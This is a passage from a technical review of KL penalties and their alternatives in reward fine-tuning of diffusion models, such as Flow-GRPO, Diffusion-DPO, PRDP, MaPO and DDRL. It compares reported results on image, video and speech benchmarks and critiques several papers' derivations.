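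A test with DiffusionNFT, which trains on finished images and needs no step probabilities, shows the same tradeoff between training time and image quality. Without a penalty, it reached 0.94 on GenEval in 400 steps, with an HPSv3 of 5.66. With β = 0.04, it took 1,200 steps to reach 0.90, but HPSv3 was 10.04. GARDO reached 0.95 in 400 steps, with an HPSv3 of 12.17. Diversity fell from 21.84 to below 15 in all of these runs, including GARDO's.

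### Evidence that a weak penalty is enough

A penalty much weaker than Flow-GRPO's may not lower the reward. In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) extended GRPO to discrete flow models, which build an image from visual tokens instead of continuous numbers. They trained the base model FUDOKI on GenEval once with β = 0.01 and once with no penalty. The two learning curves were similar, and both runs reached 0.93 after 3,300 steps. The run with the penalty scored higher on most of the other rewards, and the penalty added about 6 percent to the training time.

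It is unclear what this experiment tested, because the KL penalty that Wan and colleagues print is R − ln R − 1, where R is the 576th root of the ratio between the current and the old model. That formula would penalize distance from the old model, not the base, and would be far too weak to matter. Their clipping range keeps R within about 0.001 of 1, where the formula gives only 0.0000005. After that is multiplied by β, the reward term changes about 200,000 times as much over the same range. Since the two runs ended with clearly different quality, the code probably used the ratio to the base model, but a reader can't confirm this from the formula.

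The same paper also offers evidence for dropping the penalty, since its main image runs trained without it. The run on PickScore raised that score from 20.87 to 23.00 and improved all the other rewards measured on DrawBench. The GenEval run improved five other rewards and slightly lowered the aesthetic score. However, these experiments trained and sampled FUDOKI without classifier-free guidance, so it started from a low level, and almost any sensible reward might have improved its images. Wan and colleagues also do not measure diversity.

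*Flow-DPPO* tested three strengths of the base-model penalty on the 9-billion-parameter model FLUX2-klein. The reward combined GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, with CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2. The best strength, β = 0.001, limited an early surge in PickScore and HPSv2, which gave the slower GenEval2 reward more influence on training. The final GenEval2 score was higher than without the penalty, and no other reward ended lower. These results, shown only as training curves for one setup, suggest that a weak penalty can even speed up learning when several rewards compete, because it stops the easiest one from dominating training.

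### Replacing the penalty with more rewards or better clipping

Liang, Zhang and Yang found that a KL penalty slowed reward hacking without preventing it, so they train on several rewards at once instead. A blurred background that doesn't lower one reward may lower another. *GRPO-Guard* keeps a single reward but controls updates more carefully, on the theory that faulty clipping causes much of the overoptimization. The paper presents this as a way to avoid a heavy KL penalty.

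The experiments in *Flow-DPPO* allow a test of both ideas. They compare algorithms trained on GenEval2 alone or on the four rewards together. The paper lists no KL coefficient for these runs, so they probably used no penalty toward the base model. The PickScore and HPSv2 columns come from prompts the models had not trained on. The last column gives the KL divergence from the base model, in thousandths.

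| Base model | Trained on | Method | GenEval2 | PickScore | HPSv2 | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium | – | none | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0.210 | 0 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | GenEval2 | Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 19.33 | 0.206 | 2.34 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | GenEval2 | GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 19.94 | 0.214 | 2.05 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | GenEval2 | Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 20.45 | 0.253 | 1.16 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | four rewards | Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 22.07 | 0.349 | 3.81 |
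| SD 3.5 Medium | four rewards | GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 22.32 | 0.354 | 3.33 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | four rewards | Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 22.58 | 0.360 | 2.49 |
| FLUX2-klein | – | none | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 | 0 |
| FLUX2-klein | GenEval2 | Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.280 | 0.77 |
| FLUX2-klein | GenEval2 | GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 18.45 | 0.167 | 1.07 |
| FLUX2-klein | GenEval2 | Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.285 | 0.17 |

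Adding rewards raised PickScore and HPSv2 by a wide margin, but both were now training targets, so they no longer measure held-out quality. It also increased the models' divergence from their base in every case except *GRPO-Guard* on FLUX2-klein, where the divergence fell slightly, from 1.07 to 1.01 thousandths. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it rose from 2.34 to 3.81 with Flow-GRPO and from 1.16 to 2.49 with Flow-DPPO. Multi-reward training is therefore not a substitute for a KL penalty, because it steers the model toward images that several scorers rate highly, and the model can still lose anything that none of them measures.

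Training on extra rewards also has drawbacks. Flow-DPPO's GenEval2 score fell from 78.9 to 48.1 when it was trained on four rewards. When He et al. trained on a weighted sum of 80 percent lettering, 10 percent aesthetic score and 10 percent ImageReward, lettering improved much more slowly than with GARDO, which used the same two auxiliary models only to decide where the penalty applied. They report only learning curves for this comparison, not final image quality, so it can't show which method better preserved image quality.

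*GRPO-Guard*'s results vary with the base model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it reached the highest GenEval2 score of the three methods when trained on that reward alone, and its PickScore and HPSv2 on new prompts stayed close to the base model's. This is good evidence that poorly controlled updates cause part of the damage from Flow-GRPO. On FLUX2-klein, GRPO-Guard did worse than Flow-GRPO. PickScore fell from 20.05 to 18.45 and HPSv2 from 0.230 to 0.167, although the model had moved only half as far from its base as on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

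In the single-reward runs in the table, Flow-DPPO ended closer to the base than the other two methods and had higher PickScore and HPSv2 on new prompts. But with an alternative sampler noise schedule on FLUX2-klein, the same mask left the model farther from its base than ordinary clipping did, at 0.68 thousandths compared with 0.24. Without a penalty or a fixed limit, the distance from the base is a side effect of the update rule, and a developer can't know it in advance.

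### Which rewards need the penalty

The case for keeping the KL term is strongest for rewards that check a rule, such as OCR and GenEval. These rewards don't measure most of the image, and the penalty discourages changes to the parts they miss. In Flow-GRPO, runs with the penalty reached almost the same training scores as runs without it and kept much better image quality. GARDO's gated version is a reasonable choice when training time is short, if its auxiliary models can detect the likely damage and someone checks the result with a scorer the gate does not use.

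A learned preference reward covers much of what the quality scores measure, which is why DanceGRPO could drop the KL term without seeing a loss. Dropping it reduces variety, though, which a per-image scorer can't detect. A developer who needs one good picture per prompt may accept that, but a service that offers users four alternatives probably shouldn't. GARDO's diversity weights target variety more directly than a KL penalty does, but the GARDO paper reports diversity scores only for runs on GenEval and OCR. None of these papers compares diversity scores with and without a KL penalty at equal PickScore or HPS.

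For a mixture of rewards, the evidence favors a weak penalty over none. Each reward catches some flaws that the others miss, so the strong penalty that a single rule-based reward needs would mostly slow training. In Flow-DPPO, a β of 0.001 helped with no measured downside, though on only one model. The coefficient should be even smaller if the base model is poor, for instance because it samples without guidance, since the penalty then keeps the model's outputs close to poor images. For example, Zheng, Wang and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made Z-Image's images less clear under every reward they tried.

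Better control of individual updates helps with all of these rewards because it deals with noise in the training signal, not with what the reward leaves out. It complements the KL penalty, so a developer who adopts Flow-DPPO's mask or *GRPO-Guard*'s rescaled ratio still has to decide how far the finished model may move from its base.

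## The KL penalty hidden in Diffusion-DPO and related preference objectives

Diffusion-DPO fine-tunes an image generator on pairs of images that people have compared, without a reward model. Its loss has no separate KL term, but Wallace et al. (2023) derived it from the KL-regularized objective, and the KL coefficient β and the frozen base model still appear in it. They keep the fine-tuned model close to the base model less reliably than a penalty measured on the fine-tuned model's own images would.

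### From the tilted distribution to a preference loss

The tilted distribution gives the best model for a known reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which began with language models, uses the same formula in reverse. It treats the current model p_θ as the optimum for some unknown reward and solves for that reward:

r(x) = β·ln( p_θ(x)/p_base(x) ) + β·ln Z

Lai and colleagues call this the implicit reward. It is high for images that fine-tuning has made more likely. Nobody can compute Z, but it is the same for every image made from one prompt.

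The Bradley–Terry model turns two rewards into a probability of preference. People prefer image w to image l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). A difference of 1 gives 73 percent. Subtracting the rewards cancels Z, and training then maximizes the probability of the choices people made by minimizing

−ln σ( β·[ ln(p_θ(w)/p_base(w)) − ln(p_θ(l)/p_base(l)) ] )

A language model can compute these probabilities exactly, but a diffusion model cannot. Diffusion-DPO gets around this in three steps.

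1. It replaces each image with a whole denoising trajectory, whose probability is a product of simple steps. The KL penalty behind the loss becomes the path KL.
2. It would need the trajectories by which the fine-tuned model could have reached each image, which are hard to sample. It adds noise to the finished image instead, as in base training.
3. It draws one random step and multiplies its contribution by the number of steps, T. Because −ln σ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the average loss over single steps is at least as large as the loss for the whole trajectory.

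The bound in the third step pushes the model toward the same preference at every noise level. For example, if the scaled preference is 3 at one noise level and −1 at another, the loss at their average is 0.31, but the average of the two losses is 0.68.

For Gaussian steps, the average log-ratio reduces to a difference in denoising error. Let e_θ(w) be the squared error of the fine-tuned network when it predicts the noise added to image w, and e_base(w) the same error for the base model. The loss for one pair is −ln σ(m), with

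m = βTλ_t·{ [e_base(w) − e_θ(w)] − [e_base(l) − e_θ(l)] }

The margin m is positive if fine-tuning has improved denoising more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. The exact weight λ_t is also the weight on the squared difference between two noise predictions in DPOK's step KL. Most implementations treat λ_t as a constant, according to *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2026).

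### What β and the base model still do

The base model's errors do not depend on the weights being trained, so they affect the gradient's size, through the factor 1 − σ(m), but not its direction. This factor is 0.5 when training starts and shrinks as m grows, so the base errors help determine when a pair stops having much influence on training. Lai and colleagues end their derivation with a simpler loss that drops the logarithm and σ. The base errors are a constant in this loss and have no effect on training, although the paper describes the resulting model as still anchored to the reference.

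β determines how far the model must move before a pair stops mattering. If 75 percent of people prefer w to l, the loss is lowest at m = ln 3, or about 1.1. A larger β reaches this margin with a smaller change in the two images' probabilities, which is how the KL penalty keeps its strength in the formula. If every recorded vote on a pair goes the same way, however, the loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as m grows, and that pair never pushes the model back toward the base. Only pairs that point the other way can do so.

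The published values of β are large. *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2024) used 2,500, which it attributes to Wallace and colleagues, and Kang, Lim and colleagues started from 5,000. As a literal KL coefficient, 2,500 would barely change the model, since the odds for a pair with 75 percent agreement would change by a factor of only 1.0004. The published values probably include a factor of T and a factor from averaging the error over image coordinates. With T = 1,000 and the 16,384 coordinates of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a multiplier of 5,000 on the averaged error corresponds to βλ_t of about 0.0003 in the exact formula.

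### How drift can grow while the loss falls

The next table follows one pair with invented errors, at a single noise level and with a multiplier βTλ_t of 2,500.

| Model | Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | Margin m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1000 | 0.1100 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Lightly trained | 0.0998 | 0.1104 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| Badly drifted | 0.1500 | 0.1620 | 5 | 0.007 |

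The lightly trained model now denoises the preferred image slightly better and the rejected one slightly worse, as intended. The drifted model is about 50 percent worse on both images, but its loss is nearly zero because its error rose slightly more on the rejected image than on the preferred one.

The objective encourages drift in this direction. The error on a preferred image has a lower bound, which the base model is often already near, while the error on a rejected image can rise without limit. Raising the rejected image's error is therefore the easiest way to widen the margin. Since both images pass through the same weights, the preferred image's error may rise too.

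The loss also depends on the model's predictions only at noised versions of the dataset images. A KL penalty would average over images that the fine-tuned model generates, including kinds that appear in no pair. If the model starts to generate a kind of image that was absent from both the dataset and its earlier output, the loss does not measure the change. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that a variant called D3PO instead takes its noisy states from the model's own sampling runs.

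The KL penalty implicit in Diffusion-DPO can be weak. In an ablation, Kang, Lim and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of human choices between generated images. When they raised the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁸, the model collapsed and its ImageReward fell from 0.32 to −0.39. An explicit KL penalty can also fail at a high learning rate, but its gradient grows as the model moves away from the reference model, whereas the Diffusion-DPO gradient fades on every pair that the model already orders correctly.

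### Letting the reference model move

Kang, Lim and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO at the lower learning rate stayed close to the pre-trained model and changed its images only subtly. They concluded that it explored too little, so they updated the reference model (the one in the denominator of the log-ratio) during training.

Every 16, 32 or 64 steps, their program copies the current model into the reference, which resets the margin of every pair to zero and restores the gradient to its full size. As in DiffusionNFT, the tilts from successive stages multiply. Without a limit, the updates ruined the images. The margins and the models' prediction errors both kept growing during training, as in the last row of the table above.

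The regularizer limits how far the reference, rather than the model in training, can diverge from the pre-trained model. It estimates this divergence and freezes the reference once the estimate exceeds a threshold δ, which is 0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.002 for SDXL. GARDO, by contrast, replaces its reference when the KL grows too large.

Kang, Lim and colleagues introduce the estimate as an approximation to the reverse KL, but the formula they derive has the opposite sign. The estimate measures how much worse the reference has become at denoising a small sample of preferred training images, so it is not really a KL divergence. It is useful for detecting the kind of damage that uncontrolled updates cause, but it would not detect that a reference had moved a long way while getting better at those images.

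The paper illustrates its main idea with a schematic curve, not plotted from data, in which the preference score rises with divergence and then falls. The experiments support this shape. PickScore dropped sharply with frequent updates and no threshold, whereas training with the threshold beat ordinary Diffusion-DPO at all three update periods. The next table gives average scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic v2 test prompts.

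| Version | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, β = 5,000 | 21.36 | 27.19 | 33.84 | 5.53 | 0.32 |
| Diffusion-DPO, β = 1,000 | 21.26 | 27.16 | 33.55 | 5.55 | 0.23 |
| Diffusion-DPO, five times the learning rate | 19.75 | 24.95 | 29.81 | 4.79 | −0.39 |
| Reference returns to the pre-trained model at the threshold | 21.50 | 27.16 | 34.17 | 5.57 | 0.38 |
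| Reference freezes at the threshold | 21.88 | 27.63 | 34.40 | 5.70 | 0.58 |
| Same, with more training on noisy steps | 21.93 | 27.84 | 34.42 | 5.75 | 0.65 |

Lowering β to a fifth of its value did not help, although in theory it should let the model move further from the reference model. The gradient is proportional to β·(1 − σ(m)), so early in training a smaller β also shrinks the gradient from each pair, unless the optimizer rescales it. In a short run, lowering β may therefore have little of its theoretical effect.

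The last row also changes the noise levels used in training. Kang, Lim and colleagues found that the implicit reward was smaller and less accurate at the noisy steps. They sampled those steps more often and gave them a larger λ_t. Since λ_t multiplies β, this strengthens the implicit penalty there, and the model diverged less at those steps than with the extra sampling alone. Without reference updates, the same change made Diffusion-DPO worse on four of the five scores.

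Against ordinary Diffusion-DPO, the full method won between 67 and 70 percent of comparisons on three sets of prompts, averaged over the five scores. On SDXL it won 61 percent. PickScore comes from the same project as the training data, so its 75 percent win rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the least independent evidence. The full method also won on the other four scores. But all five scores rate single images, and the paper reports no diversity score, so the gain could have come with a loss of variety.

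### Regressing the difference in reward

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, start from the same optimum but keep the reward model. For two images a and b from the same prompt, the tilted distribution requires

ln(p_θ(a)/p_base(a)) − ln(p_θ(b)/p_base(b)) = (r(a) − r(b))/β

where the probabilities are those of the full denoising trajectories. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides. Deng and colleagues prove that it is zero for all pairs exactly when the model is the optimum of the reward minus β times the path KL.

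Unlike Diffusion-DPO, this loss has a finite target. If two images score 0.8 and 0.3 and β is 0.5, the left side should be 1. If it has reached 1.4, the gradient pushes it back toward 1, whereas Diffusion-DPO would keep increasing the preferred image's relative likelihood. PRDP also generates its pairs with a recent copy of the model in training, so the loss is computed on images close to what the model currently makes. In a test with equal numbers of reward queries and updates, training on fresh images took about a tenth of the run to match the final result of training on 51,200 base-model images, and then kept improving.

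To test the effect of the penalty, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic score, with 45 animal names as prompts. This score does not depend on the prompt, so a model can raise it by ignoring the animal. After 250 rounds of 512 images, DDPO, which has no KL penalty, generated similar pictures for every prompt. PRDP with β = 10 improved the aesthetic score and still generated the right animals. Evaluation with HPSv2 and PickScore, which depend on the prompt and were not used in training, confirmed this.

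DDPO and PRDP differ in more than the penalty, so comparing PRDP runs with different penalty strengths β is fairer. With β = 0.1, PRDP collapsed as DDPO did, with an even higher aesthetic score. HPSv2 and PickScore recovered as β increased, so the collapse depended on the strength of the penalty.

In their main experiments, Deng and colleagues used far smaller values, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶, for rewards such as HPSv2. At the smaller value, a difference of 0.01 in HPSv2 gives a target of more than 3,000 for the log-ratio, which no usable model could reach. The loss then in effect just pushes the model to favor the higher-scoring image. Clipping against the previous copy of the model probably kept those runs stable, since without it the images soon turned to noise.

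The method did scale well. When trained on more than 100,000 prompts, PRDP raised HPSv2 from 0.269 to 0.318 on a sample of those prompts, while DDPO lowered it to 0.246. Deng and colleagues say DDPO failed because it needs an average score for each prompt, which it can't estimate when each prompt comes up only about five times in training.

### The case against a reference model

Hong, Paul and colleagues argue that comparing with the base model can do harm. For example, a developer may want cartoons from a model that generates photographs. Diffusion-DPO only trains the model to favor the preferred image over the rejected one more than the base model does. If the base model strongly favors photographs, the fine-tuned model can do this and still generate them. They call this reference mismatch. Earlier sections used the term for a fault in distance measures, but here the mismatch is in the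 training signal.

Suppose the base model generates photographs 10,000 times as often as cartoons, and 90 percent of people prefer the cartoon. At the optimum, the odds of a cartoon rise by a factor of 9^(1/β). At β = 0.5 this factor is 81, and cartoons still make up less than 1 percent of the output. At β = 0.2 it is about 59,000, and they make up 86 percent. By this calculation, a low enough β should make most of the output cartoons. Hong, Paul and colleagues trained Diffusion-DPO with β values of 50, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, and none produced cartoons when the prompt also contained words such as "photograph". These runs may have ended long before the optimum.

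Their method, MaPO, removes the base model from the loss, which has two parts. The first is the usual denoising error on the preferred image, which trains the model to generate such images. The second rewards a higher score for the preferred image than for the rejected one, where an image with denoising error e has the score e/(exp(e) − 1). This score lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much the model can gain by denoising rejected images badly.

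Hong, Paul and colleagues trained SDXL on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred image was a cartoon or pixel art and the rejected one was realistic. GPT-4o then compared images for 100 new prompts and chose MaPO's over Diffusion-DPO's in at least 73 percent of the cartoon comparisons and nearly all of the pixel-art ones. In a second test, where the rejected images were sexual, it judged MaPO's images safer in 87 percent of comparisons.

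*Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, extended the comparison to more tasks and measured the mismatch by how similar the base model's images were to the training images. MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO grew with the mismatch, from cultural representation to safety to style. On general preferences, where the mismatch was lowest, the two methods tied on PickScore (22.9 each) and nearly tied on HPSv2.1 (31.2 and 31.1), while MaPO led on the aesthetic score (6.34 to 6.03). MaPO also cut training time by 14.5 percent because it doesn't run a second network.

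These results don't isolate the effect of dropping the reference model, because MaPO also trains directly on the preferred images. In the 2024 cartoon test, that training alone did better than Diffusion-DPO. Adding the same term to Diffusion-DPO would show how much of MaPO's lead comes from dropping the reference, but neither version of the paper reports such a run. On the personalization task, which had the largest mismatch, Direct Consistency Optimization uses a reference model and still scored 89.1 for similarity to the target object, against 89.5 for MaPO. This gives some reason to doubt that much of the lead comes from dropping the reference.

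Kang, Lim and colleagues offer a partial reply by updating the reference as the model trains, which should reduce the mismatch over time. On SDXL, their method beat a public MaPO model in 81 percent of comparisons on PickScore, 75 percent on HPSv2 and 66 percent on ImageReward, but only 45 percent on the aesthetic score. The comparisons used general prompts, where Hong, Paul and colleagues expect a reference model to do the least harm. They show that a reference can help when preferred images resemble the base model's, but not whether a model trained with a moving reference would also learn a new style.

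## Using the original denoising loss as an anchor

Reward fine-tuning can continue the base model's original training at the same time. Along with the reward-driven updates, the training program keeps running the base-training step on images from a dataset. For a velocity model the loss becomes

reward loss + η·E‖v_θ(x_t) − (x_T − x_0)‖²

where x_0 is a dataset image and η sets how strongly the denoising term counts. The dataset can hold real pictures or images that the base model generated in advance.

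### A KL penalty in the opposite direction

The denoising loss is also a KL penalty, but in the opposite direction. It bounds the forward KL, KL(data‖model), whereas the usual penalty bounds the reverse KL, KL(model‖base). *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng, et al., 2025) bases its method on this result.

Take a dataset image and add noise to it in T small steps. Call the probability of the resulting trajectory q. The sampler runs in the other direction and gives the same trajectory its own probability, p_θ. For a given original image, the state before x_t has a Gaussian distribution under q, and its mean is the sampler's formula with the true noise ε in place of the prediction ε_θ. Each step therefore contributes a squared difference:

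KL(q‖p_θ) = C + Σ_t w_t·E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖²

C does not depend on the weights θ, and w_t is the step weight in DPOK's step KL. Like the path KL, the right-hand side is an upper bound on the divergence between finished images, which in this case is KL(data‖model).

The loss splits further. Let ε* be the best possible prediction at x_t, the average of ε over all the images that could have produced x_t. Then

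E‖ε − ε_θ‖² = E‖ε* − ε_θ‖² + E‖ε − ε*‖²

Training cannot change the last term. If the base model had learned its data perfectly, ε* would be the base model's prediction, and the remaining term would be the squared difference between the fine-tuned and base predictions, which DPOK penalizes. The only difference between the two penalties would then be that the denoising loss compares the networks at noised dataset images, while the reverse KL compares them at states the fine-tuned sampler reaches.

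### Losing one kind of image and inventing another

Suppose that for some prompt, half the images in the data show beaches and half show mountains, and one image per million has a glossy artifact. The table gives both divergences for four fine-tuned models.

| Fine-tuned model | Beach | Mountain | Glossy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly loses the mountain | 99% | 1% | 1 in a million | 1.61 | 0.64 |
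| Loses the mountain | 100% | 0% | 1 in a million | infinite | 0.69 |
| Draws some glossy images | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| Draws mostly glossy images | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.69 | 6.2 |

Reverse KL averages over the images that the model generates. These include no mountains once the model has lost them, so the penalty for losing them never exceeds 0.69. Forward KL averages over the data, half of which are mountains, so it grows without limit as mountains disappear from the model's output. Glossy images hardly occur in the data, so generating them can make reverse KL large, but it raises forward KL only by displacing beaches and mountains. A model that generates glossy images half the time has a forward KL of 0.69.

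The table holds for any model, unlike the textbook objection that reverse KL is mode-seeking. The table suggests using forward KL to counter lost variety and reverse KL to counter artifacts.

### Early uses with images and speech

Mixing pre-training gradients into reinforcement learning began with language models. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 2 in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They trained with a policy gradient on millions of prompts and took one step on the denoising loss after each round of reward updates. That step used images from a set of 12 million with high aesthetic scores in the LAION-5B web collection. Human raters preferred the fine-tuned model's images to the base model's 80.3 percent of the time.

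Without the denoising loss, the model drew grainy, less realistic pictures. The paper supports this with sample images but no scores, and it does not give the weight of the loss. Its comparison runs show that the loss is not enough by itself. Two rival methods, ReFL and RAFT, also trained on pre-training images. ReFL reached the highest ImageReward, 1.290 compared with 0.845 for Zhang and colleagues' method, but its images were full of excess detail and high-frequency noise. RAFT, which fine-tunes on the model's own best-scoring images, diverged.

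The generated images also became less varied, even with the denoising loss. The paper measures how far the mix of skin tones in generated portraits is from an even split over four classes. This distance rose from 0.567 for the base model to 0.659 after training on ImageReward.

*DLPO* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2024) included the denoising loss in the reward. It fine-tuned WaveGrad 2, a diffusion model that generates speech, to raise UTMOS, an automatic prediction of how listeners would rate a recording. The reward for each sample was its UTMOS score minus the denoising error, with a weight of 1 on both. NISQA, a second automatic rating, was held out for evaluation.

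| Method | UTMOS (trained on) | NISQA | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.90 | 3.74 | 1.5 |
| DDPO, no penalty | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.1 |
| DPOK | 3.18 | 3.76 | 1.1 |
| Denoising error only | 3.16 | 3.45 | 1.4 |
| DLPO | 3.65 | 4.02 | 1.2 |

In a listening test of an earlier version, 11 people compared 20 pairs of recordings. They preferred DLPO in 67 percent of comparisons and the base model in 14 percent. These are good results for speech quality, but the paper tried only one penalty weight per method.

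DLPO, however, measures the denoising error on speech the model has just generated, not on real recordings, so its penalty does not bound KL(data‖model) or act as a data anchor. A model that always produced the same clip could learn to denoise that clip almost perfectly, and its penalty would then be close to zero.

### Data-regularized reinforcement learning

Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (DDRL), which Ye and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, uses forward KL to limit artifacts, although the table favors reverse KL for that purpose. Their argument is about how the networks behave rather than the properties of the divergences. As the reward drives the sampler away from ordinary images, it reaches states that rarely occurred in base training. The base model's predictions are unreliable there, so staying close to them does little to prevent artifacts, and small differences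 from them at each step can add up.

Their evidence comes from Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's video generator, which they trained using Flow-GRPO with β = 0.1, ten times the value they chose for their main comparison. The measured KL leveled off midway through training, but noise textures still appeared in later videos, so a stable KL doesn't guarantee clean videos. Unreliable predictions may not have been the cause, though, because a reward that favors such textures could produce them even with a perfect base model.

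Forward KL needs only samples from the reference model, not its predictions. Since the reference model learned to imitate a dataset, DDRL draws the samples from that dataset. If the dataset is unavailable, the base model generates images once, before training. The objective is

E[λ((r(x_0) − c)/β)] − KL(q‖p_θ), with λ(u) = −exp(−u)

where the first average runs over the fine-tuned model's images, and c = β·ln Z, with Z the average of exp(r/β) over the data.

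The transform λ is there to correct the optimum, since plain forward KL does not lead to the tilted distribution. Write u for (r(x) − c)/β. At the optimum, the derivative of the objective with respect to p(x) must be the same for every image:

λ(u) + p_data(x)/p(x) = μ, so p(x) = p_data(x)/(μ + exp(−u))

With μ = 0 this becomes p_data(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, which already sums to one, so the optimum is the data distribution tilted by the reward. If the data are samples from the base model, an image-level reverse KL penalty gives the same distribution.

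According to NVIDIA, the implementation departs from this theorem by omitting λ to keep reward scales comparable. It also replaces c with the group's mean reward, divides by the group's standard deviation and drops the step weights w_t. Without λ, and ignoring the standardization, the optimum is the same as for plain forward KL, β·p_data(x)/(Λ − r(x)).

Omitting λ can change the optimum substantially. Suppose that beaches and mountains are equally common in the data, with rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, beaches make up 0.005 percent of the tilted distribution but 4.8 percent of the forward KL optimum, so omitting λ preserves more low-reward images than the theorem predicts. Now suppose that beaches and mountains both have a reward of 0 and that a glossy image, absent from the data, has a reward of 5. At β = 1, a model at the optimum of the exact DDRL objective never generates the glossy image,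 whereas a model at the optimum without λ generates it 80 percent of the time.

DDRL also uses less memory than an ordinary KL penalty, which needs a frozen copy of the base network. For a model with 14 billion parameters, that copy takes about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. DDRL needs only the stored images or videos. The saving matters most when training changes all the weights, because with LoRA, switching off the adapter recovers the base model.

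The denoising loss adds computation. With 8 videos per prompt and 10 trained steps, computing it at every step doubles the network evaluations from 80 to 160, while computing it once per video raises them only to 88. Ye and colleagues call the once-per-video version equally effective, but its image-to-video reward was lower, at 0.143 compared with 0.180. Its text-to-video reward was similar, at 0.636 compared with 0.627.

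### Results on video and lettering

The main experiments used more than a million GPU-hours. The reward in the next table is the average of the VideoAlign scores for text alignment, motion quality and visual quality. All methods trained for 128 iterations, because the videos from DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO were worse than the base model's by iteration 256.

| Cosmos2.5 size | Method | Text-to-video reward | Text alignment | Image-to-video reward | Text alignment |
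|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Base model | 0.408 | 1.69 | 0.079 | 1.57 |
| 2 billion | DanceGRPO | 0.715 | 1.50 | 0.254 | 1.46 |
| 2 billion | Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | 1.67 | 0.069 | 1.57 |
| 2 billion | DDRL | 0.604 | 1.76 | 0.177 | 1.61 |
| 14 billion | Base model | 0.359 | 1.58 | 0.058 | 1.46 |
| 14 billion | DanceGRPO | 0.494 | 1.47 | 0.160 | 1.38 |
| 14 billion | Flow-GRPO | 0.476 | 1.72 | 0.128 | 1.55 |
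| 14 billion | DDRL | 0.555 | 1.72 | 0.134 | 1.51 |

DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty, raised the average reward but lowered text alignment in every setting. DDRL raised all three component scores in every setting. It was the only method to do so on the smaller model, but Flow-GRPO also raised all three on the larger one, contrary to Ye and colleagues' claim that only DDRL did.

In about 9,600 blind comparisons, voters preferred DDRL's videos to those of the base model and both competing methods in every setting. About half of the 15 voters had co-written the paper, and they may have recognized one competing method's videos by their oversaturated look.

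For lettering, Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the OCR reward, using images from the base model as the anchor. The votes column gives the percentage of comparisons with DDRL that each method won, minus the percentage it lost.

| Model | OCR | CLIPScore | PickScore | ImageReward | Votes against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.566 | 0.321 | 0.865 | 1.13 | – |
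| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.309 | 0.837 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 0.313 | 0.855 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.320 | 0.865 | 1.14 | 0 |

DDRL scored about 0.02 lower on OCR but kept the three held-out scores at the base model's level. These runs lasted only about 300 iterations, so the paper does not show how DDRL compares at higher rewards. DDRL also used a third of Flow-GRPO's standard learning rate, which may account for part of the difference. None of the scores measures diversity, where forward KL should help most.

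DDRL may also remove the need to fine-tune a model on high-quality data before reinforcement learning, as developers often do. Ye and colleagues skipped this 20,000-iteration stage and ran DDRL directly on the pre-trained model. The reward was comparable, and the denoising loss was 0.119, compared with 0.121 for the two-stage version.

### Drawing the reward from the data

Data can also supply the reward itself. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich et al., 2026) trains a classifier to distinguish real images from the base model's. The reward is ln(D/(1 − D)), where D is the classifier's probability that an image is real. This estimates ln(p_data/p_base), so at β = 1 the tilted distribution is the data distribution. Suppose 90 percent of the hands in the data are well formed, but only half of the base model's are. The rewards are then ln(0.9/0.5) for well-formed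 hands and ln(0.1/0.5) for malformed ones, and tilting by them makes 90 percent of the hands well formed.

The classifier takes only features from a frozen image-recognition network as input, so it can't rely on meaningless pixel patterns. The method therefore makes the smallest change to the base model, measured by reverse KL, that matches the data in those features. Training uses adjoint matching. On SiT without guidance, the method lowered the Fréchet distance to real images from 9.38 to 2.62 in Inception features and from 88.2 to 19.3 in DINOv3 features. Scores on human-preference rewards also rose, although training did not use them. Preference training that started from the corrected model reached a better trade-off between reward and image fidelity, with less oversaturation, but it still needs its own restraint.

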